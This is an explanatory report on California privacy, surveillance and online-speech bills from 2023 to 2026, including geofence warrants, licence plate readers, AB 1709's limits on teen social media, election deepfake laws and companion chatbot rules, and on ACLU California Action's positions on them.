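One geofence warrant in Los Angeles County covered an area the size of 24 football fields for several hours during a Friday morning commute. Bloomberg Law reported that Google received 11,500 geofence warrants nationwide in 2020, up from fewer than 1,000 in 2018.

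AB 793, a 2023 bill by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, would have barred government bodies from requesting reverse warrants and courts from issuing them. ACLU California Action supported the bill, according to the coalition fact sheet in its *AB 793 (Bonta)* (2023). The bill was part of a package on reproductive health, but the fact sheet explains that a ban limited to abortion investigations would not work, because police could ask who had been near a grocery store next to a Planned Parenthood clinic without mentioning the clinic.

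Police and prosecutors told legislators they needed these warrants. Piedmont Exedra described a case in which prosecutors used evidence from one against Daniel Meza, who pleaded guilty, and Walter Meneses, who pleaded no contest. Bonta promised to narrow the ban, and the Assembly passed the bill by a small margin, but it went no further. The ACLU of Northern California's *Stop Reverse Demand Warrants (AB 793)* lists it as inactive.

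In June 2026 the US Supreme Court gave people some of this protection. In *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about a credit union robbery, it held that police carry out a search when they obtain a phone's location history from a company. Police will generally need a warrant to do this (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). The court left a lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant in the case was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2026, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*). AB 793 would have gone further by banning these searches even with a warrant.

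### Surveillance bills of 2025 and 2026

| Bill | Subject | ACLU California Action |
|---|---|---|
| SB 690 | Lawsuits over tracking by companies | Joint statement against it, 2025 |
| SB 274 | Licence plate readers | Not established |
| SB 1013 | Licence plate readers | No recorded position, 1 July 2026 |
| AB 1883 | Workplace surveillance | No recorded position, 16 April 2026 |
| AB 2564 | Prices set from personal data | Not established |

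Licence plate readers are cameras that record passing cars and store the plate, time and place in a searchable database. Police compare the plates with a "hot list" of wanted vehicles, but they also keep records of cars that don't match. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated license plate recognition systems* (2026) cites a state audit which found that only 400,000 of 320 million images in Los Angeles had matched a hot list. It also describes a Texas officer who searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman and logged the reason as "had an abortion, search for female".

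Senator Sabrina Cervantes's SB 1013 would have required public agencies to delete license plate records that matched no hot list after 30 days, and barred searches without a case number. Newsom had vetoed her similar SB 274 in 2025, partly because police may not know they need a record until months later. The committee's staff replied that opponents had supplied no figures on older cases solved with such records. A later version of SB 1013 would have let police keep records older than 60 days but required a warrant to search them. Cervantes will try again in 2027, according to her office's *Automated License Plate Recognition Reform*.

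The affiliates have taken their own positions on plate readers. The ACLU of Northern California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued San Jose over warrantless police searches. ACLU-SDIC, the San Diego affiliate, called in August 2026 for the city to end its plate reader contracts, according to its *Privacy & Technology* page. Neither position shows whether ACLU California Action would have accepted the limits in SB 1013.

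AB 1883 banned employers from using emotion detection. The April 2026 version also barred them from collecting neural data, such as brainwaves, and from drawing inferences from a worker's gait. They could use face recognition only to unlock devices or secure areas. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026) describes call-centre software that monitored whether workers sounded happy enough.

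Business groups said the bill would also stop useful tools, such as ones that detect shouting, calls for help or unsafe driving. The hardest case is a headband that reads miners' brainwaves to warn them when they are tired. The April text allowed safety tools only if they collected no neural data, so it would have banned the headband even if the device prevented accidents. But the data may belong to the mining company rather than the miner.

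AB 1883 became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*, describes the final bill as a ban on AI that infers emotional state and on collecting neural data. Senate amendments had removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

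AB 2564 would stop retailers from using personal information, such as age, location or search history, to set prices based on what they think a customer will pay, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *AB 2564 Surveillance Pricing Coalition Support Letter* (2026). The Senate passed it 22 to 14 on 31 August 2026. LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026) shows that the Assembly had yet to agree to the amendments that day, and it is unconfirmed whether the bill became law.

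## Free speech and access to the internet

The First Amendment bars the government from restricting people's freedom to speak, and to read or watch what others say. California bills meant to protect children from social media, or voters from fake videos, can conflict with this right, which ACLU California Action defends. The group opposed AB 1709, on children and social media, and AB 2655, on fake election videos, and committee staff quoted its letters on both. It is unconfirmed whether either position changed after later amendments.

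| Bill | Subject | Date of the record | ACLU California Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2655 | Election deepfakes on large platforms | 2 July 2024 | Oppose |
| AB 2839 | Election deepfakes in campaign material | 2 July 2024 | No recorded position |
| SB 976 | Personalised feeds for minors | 2024 | Not established |
| AB 1043 | Age signals from devices | 2025 | Not established |
| SB 243 and AB 1064 | Companion chatbots | 2025 | Not established |
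| AB 1709 | Social media accounts for under-16s | 16 April 2026 | No recorded position |
| AB 1709 | Social media accounts for under-16s | 21 April 2026 | Oppose |
| AB 1709 | Version after the summer amendments | 2026 | Not established |

### How courts test a law that burdens speech

When a law restricts speech, a court asks whether the restriction depends on content, meaning the topic or the message. A rule against showing teenagers videos about dieting depends on content, but a ban on autoplaying videos does not, because it applies equally to a dieting video and a chemistry lesson.

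Courts presume that a content-based law is unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

Courts treat a law that looks neutral as content-based if the state can justify it only by pointing to what the speech says. For example, a ban on teenagers' accounts would risk being treated this way if the state defended it mainly by citing the harm that dieting videos do.

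### AB 1709 as a ban on accounts

Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's AB 1709 began as a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. It covered platforms that offered an "addictive feed" as a significant part of their service. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Covered platforms* (2026), the staff analysis for the hearing on 21 April, explains that a feed counted as addictive if the platform used information about the viewer or their device to select or rank users' posts. Private messages did not count, and neither did posts that a user had expressly asked to see, as long as videos in those posts did not start automatically.

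Covered platforms had to refuse accounts to under-16s, delete existing accounts held by under-16s, and check users' ages. They could use the age data only for that check and had to delete it as soon as the check was complete. Penalties were up to $25,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and up to $50,000 for a knowing one.

ACLU California Action's two main objections were that the ban would cut young people off from "the primary communication and community spaces of modern life", restricting far more than specific harmful behaviour, and that compulsory age verification would end anonymity for all users, including adults.

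The letter's legal evidence was weaker than it appeared. ACLU California Action cited rulings against similar laws by judges in Georgia, Florida and Utah, which it took from a youth rights group's web page. But in November 2025, before the hearing, the federal appeals court that covers Florida voted two to one not to block that state's ban on accounts for children under 14, which gave the other side a precedent.

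ACLU California Action was not listed as an opponent at the hearing five days earlier, although both committees considered the text of 14 April. The later hearing added only the penalty amounts. The group may have sent its letter late.

In a letter of 9 April published by the Woodhull Foundation (2026), a coalition of other opponents went further, objecting that the bill took decisions away from parents as well as young people. Committee staff credited the letter to the Trevor Project, LGBT Tech, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and others, so it is evidence only of their views.

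### Design or speech

Lowenthal replied that the bill was "not about speech or content" but about harmful product design. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that co-sponsored it, argued that endless scrolling and constant notifications exploit younger adolescents' vulnerabilities. Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee agreed that the restriction was probably content-neutral. They said it differed from California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 2011, because that ban restricted games based on their content.

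The supporters' evidence complicates this defence. Some of it concerns design. For example, an internal Meta project found that hiding public "like" counts reduced negative social comparison among teenagers. But Mothers Against Media Addiction also cited the 52.4 million posts about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders that Meta removed in 2024. The more California relies on evidence like that, the more its law looks like a response to what the posts say.

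The case for the bill also depends on how much harm social media does. *Covered platforms* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for 16 April, reports correlations of 0.10 to 0.15 between social media use and lower well-being, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. Squaring those figures shows that social media use is associated with about 1% to 2% of the variation in well-being. The staff pointed out that the correlation between lead exposure and children's IQ is similar, at 0.11, and was enough to justify a public health campaign. But a correlation of any size doesn't show which factor causes the other. Researchers who support the bill say that 19 of 24 experiments or near-experiments found significant harm.

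The harm seems to be concentrated among heavy users. In one study of 6,595 adolescents, those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. Opponents cited a study of 100,000 adolescents in which moderate users did best, and the committee's staff accepted that light users may do better than non-users. If so, a ban on accounts also burdens teenagers who aren't harmed, so it fits the problem less well than a limit on the features that keep people scrolling.

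Supporters answered that teenagers without accounts could still search YouTube or Reddit and watch whatever a friend recommended. That preserves much of their access to information, but people generally need an account to post, comment or join a group. The committee's staff conceded that isolated teenagers would lose "a community of friends".

How well bans work is also in doubt. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025, and platforms closed 4.7 million accounts. A few months later, nearly 70% of under-16s reportedly still had access, partly because the companies' checks were lax. Supporters say even an imperfect ban can change what is normal among teenagers, as speed limits do among drivers. Stricter checks would make a ban more effective but would worsen the problem with anonymity.

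### Why age checks affect both privacy and speech

A platform has to check everyone's age to find the users under 16. An adult who wants to ask about an abortion, or complain under a false name about an employer, must first prove their age. Checking an identity document ties the account to a name, at least briefly, and a face scan collects biometric data. Some people will stay off the platform rather than submit to either, so age checks reduce speech as well as privacy.

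The April version of AB 1709 relied on the milder method in AB 1043, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. From 2027, AB 1043 lets parents record a child's age bracket on a phone or computer. Apps receive only the bracket (under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, or adult), and no one has to show a passport. ACLU California Action's warning, which drew on a Massachusetts debate about adults having to hand over biometric data, applies less well to this system than to document checks or face scans.

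But a child might not be identified as one if their parents never set up the device or if they borrow an adult's. Platforms facing penalties for each minor they miss have a reason to demand stronger proof, especially because AB 1709 set no penalty for wrongly turning away a 17-year-old. Even with limits on reuse, age data could be breached before it is deleted. EFF points out that age-verification services have already been breached repeatedly.

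In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. The court accepted that this burdens adults' access to lawful speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny and held that adults have no First Amendment right to avoid the check. The ruling weakened part of the argument against age checks, because opponents can no longer assume that the loss of anonymity is enough to defeat a law.

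The decision does not settle the question for social media. States may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and the Texas checks enforce that limit, but most social media posts are lawful for a 15-year-old to read. EPIC (2026), the privacy group that had also worked on SB 690, argued in June that minors have a First Amendment right to use social media, citing a line of Supreme Court cases that began with *Reno v. ACLU* in 1997.

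### What courts have allowed

California had already passed two broad laws on children's use of the internet. The Age-Appropriate Design Code (AB 2273, 2022) covers online services that children are likely to use. Its requirements include strong default privacy settings and an assessment of each service's risks to children. SB 976 (2024) bars platforms from giving minors addictive feeds without a parent's consent. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws.

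| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling violent games to minors | Struck down, 2011 | Content-based; failed strict scrutiny |
| Design Code: risk assessments | Blocked, 2026 | Content-based; failed strict scrutiny |
| SB 976: hiding like counts from minors | Blocked, 2025 | Content-based; failed strict scrutiny |
| SB 976: minors' accounts private by default | Allowed, 2025 | Content-neutral and narrow enough |
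| Florida: no accounts for under-14s | Allowed for now, 2025 | Content-neutral; likely to pass intermediate scrutiny |
| Texas: age checks on pornography sites | Upheld, 2025 | Passed intermediate scrutiny |
| SB 976: no personalised feeds without consent | Allowed for now, 2026 | Feeds not expressive |

The results depend on each provision, not on the general aim of protecting children. A company can hardly assess whether its service exposes children to harmful material without judging the material. But making an account private changes who can see a post regardless of its content.

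The status of the Design Code's age checks is less clear. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's staff wrote that the courts had blocked the code's age-estimation rule, but the privacy committee's staff wrote that it had been allowed to take effect. The appeals court left open the question of SB 976's age checks because those rules do not start until 2027.

That court also decided that individual companies, not NetChoice, had to bring the challenge to SB 976's limits on feeds. Meta, Google and TikTok sued in November 2025, according to MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Sue To Block California Law Restricting Recommendations*. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the limits while the case continues. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he considered a ban on posts about self-harm to be expression because the platform is making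 a value judgement, but saw no such judgement in showing cat videos because software predicts that the user will watch them. He called the resulting feed "merely a mirror" of the user's interests.

This reasoning would help California defend AB 1709 against the companies, but it deals with the companies' own speech, while ACLU California Action's letter was about the platforms' users. Even if a feed is not the company's speech, the posts in it are other people's speech, and a teenager may have a right to see them.

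### AB 1709 after the summer amendments

In April 2026 the bill's text barred under-16s from any account on a covered platform, although the judiciary committee's staff thought a platform could "in theory" offer them accounts without the addictive features. In July legislators amended the bill to allow such accounts explicitly.

Digital rights groups disagreed about how much the amendments had changed the bill. EPIC had offered to support the bill if it was amended. It had warned in June that courts would quickly strike down a ban on access and might set precedents against better laws. EPIC welcomed the new version because it regulated design and preserved young people's access to digital social spaces. EFF still called the bill a ban. In its *Request for veto* (2026), EFF argued that a "dysfunctional, stripped-down version of social media" would itself violate young people's rights, and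 that the bill still made platforms verify ages.

EPIC's reading of the text is better, since a 15-year-old may now keep an account. EFF could still prove right in practice if platforms decide that accounts without personalised feeds aren't worth offering. The amendments partly addressed ACLU California Action's objection about access but did little about its other objection, which concerned anonymity. The amendments alone don't show whether the group remained opposed.

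The legislature passed AB 1709 on 31 August with no votes against it on either floor, and Newsom signed it on 10 September, as CalMatters and Common Sense Media reported. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Sues California Attorney General Bonta Over AB 1709 Ban* (2026), a summary of Meta's complaint, the final law names two features, personalised feeds and autoplay. The Attorney General can add others by regulation.

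Meta, TikTok and Google all challenged AB 1709 in federal court in early November (Lecher, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*, 2026). They argue that it overrides their editorial discretion and parents' choices (The Dispute Index, *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits*, 2026). Davila's ruling makes the argument about editorial discretion harder to win. The argument about parents is stronger than it was against SB 976, because SB 976 lets a parent agree to a personalised feed, while AB 1709 bars the features for under-16s whatever their parents want.

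### Election deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made or altered with software. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. California legislators responded that year with two bills that restricted what people could see or share before an election.

AB 2655, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024) describes the version of 11 June. For 120 days before an election, platforms had to block deceptive content that falsely showed candidates saying or doing something, if it was likely to harm their chances. They had to label some other fakes. Candidates and officials who reported a post could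 go to court if the platform did not reply within 36 hours or if they disagreed with the reply. Satire and parody were exempt.

ACLU California Action opposed the bill. It wrote that the First Amendment protects content made with AI as it does other speech, unless the content falls within a recognised exception such as libel or fraud. On this view, political speech stays protected even when it is false or confusing, so the state can act against a deepfake that defames someone but can't restrict one only because it is false.

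The committee's staff found a more specific fault in AB 2655's standard for holding platforms liable. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials who sue over false statements about their official conduct must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. AB 2655 made a platform liable if it merely should have known that a post met the bill's definition. The bill required malice from the post's creator but presumed it in many cases, so the platform would have to prove that a stranger had acted without malice.

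The staff wrote that Berman had agreed to amendments "in response to these concerns". Under the amendments, a platform would be liable only if it knew that a post was covered or acted with reckless disregard. Berman also dropped the word "sending", which might have led platforms to scan private messages, and a duty to keep blocked posts for five years. These changes met part of the constitutional objection and removed two threats to privacy. The bill still required platforms to block political speech, and they still risked more by leaving a fake up than by removing a genuine video.

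AB 2839, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, targeted people and committees that knowingly distributed deceptive election material with malice. Plaintiffs had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Elections* (2024) lists EFF as an opponent but does not list ACLU California Action on either side. The malice requirement made the bill easier to defend than AB 2655, but there is no evidence that this explains the group's absence from the list.

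Both bills became law, but a federal judge later blocked them. The judge blocked AB 2839 on First Amendment grounds despite its malice requirement. The judge blocked AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The ruling on AB 2655 therefore didn't decide whether ACLU California Action's constitutional argument was right.

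### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are AI systems built to hold continuing, personal conversations. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires their operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's bill on children's use of chatbots, did not become law in 2025, and its supporters promised to try again.

In September 2026 Newsom signed a broader law named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. CalMatters reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported it. An alert could save a child's life, but a teenager who fears a parent's reaction may avoid confiding in the chatbot.

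ACLU California Action's letter on AB 2655 offers only limited guidance on companion chatbots. It defended people who use AI to make political speech, whereas a companion chatbot generates its own side of the conversation. Users may still have a right to receive what it writes, as they do with a book, but a chatbot, unlike a book, may be able to detect signs that a user is in danger.
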